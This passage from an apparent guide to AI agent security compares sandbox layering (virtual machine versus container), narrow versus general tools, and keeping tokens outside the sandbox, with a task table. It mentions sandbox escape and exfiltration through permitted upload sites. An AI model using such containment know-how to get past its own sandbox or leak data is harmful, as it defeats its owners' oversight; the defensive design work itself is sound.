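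The second barrier should fail for different reasons from the first. Running the command-line sandbox inside a virtual machine works well because the virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who escapes the sandbox reaches a machine that holds only the project. A container around the sandbox is easier to set up, but some containers force the sandbox into a weaker mode. Neither arrangement stops an attacker from sending data to an upload site that both layers permit.

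### Choosing a narrow or a general tool

A sandbox controls what happens on the agent's machine but has little control over what an outside service does with a permitted request. Narrow tools are therefore better for actions that affect money, other people or public records, while general tools are better for varied work on files that a person can inspect or restore.

| Task | Better choice | Reason |
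|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | Narrow tool | The steps rarely vary, and a mistake costs money |
| Repair an unfamiliar program | Sandboxed command line | Nobody can list the commands beforehand |
| Analyse a 10,000-row spreadsheet | Code tool with no network | The work needs only the file and some calculation |
| Buy from a shop that has no API | Browser with a request filter | No narrow tool exists |
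| Publish the repaired program | Narrow tool outside the sandbox | Customers will install whatever it releases |

The second and last rows belong to the same job. The agent can use the command line freely inside the sandbox, then propose its changes to one repository through a narrow tool. The sandbox holds no GitHub token, and the tool accepts no other destination. This setup suits the coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe, whose needs change from task to task, because the owner can change the project folder and the destination without changing the tools.

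A sandboxed command line takes more effort to build than a plain one, and the developer still has to read the proposed changes because the sandbox can't detect a harmful line in otherwise useful code. That effort isn't worthwhile for a job with only a few fixed steps, such as refunds, so the owner should leave out the command line.
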